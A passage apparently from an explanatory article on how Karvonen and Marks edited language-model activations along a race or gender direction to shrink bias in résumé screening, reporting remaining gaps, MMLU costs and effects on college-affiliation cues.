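2. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along this direction.
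3. When the model reads a new résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is v's position along the direction u. After the edit, every text has the same position b, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. The rest of the activation doesn't change.

They found the directions with simple synthetic texts, but the edit also worked on real résumés and in the realistic prompts. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two of the four models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. The method requires access to the model's internals, so they could test it only on open models.

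The edit also reduced the effect of less obvious signals of race. When Karvonen and Marks removed names and added a college affiliation, models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit made this gap much smaller, although the edit was built from texts that signalled race in other ways. This suggests the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

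These results are about average interview rates, so they don't show how many individual decisions still change with the name. The edit also doesn't make up for the two years of experience that Anna Reed lost. Doing so would require the model to take her gender into account, which the edit is designed to prevent.
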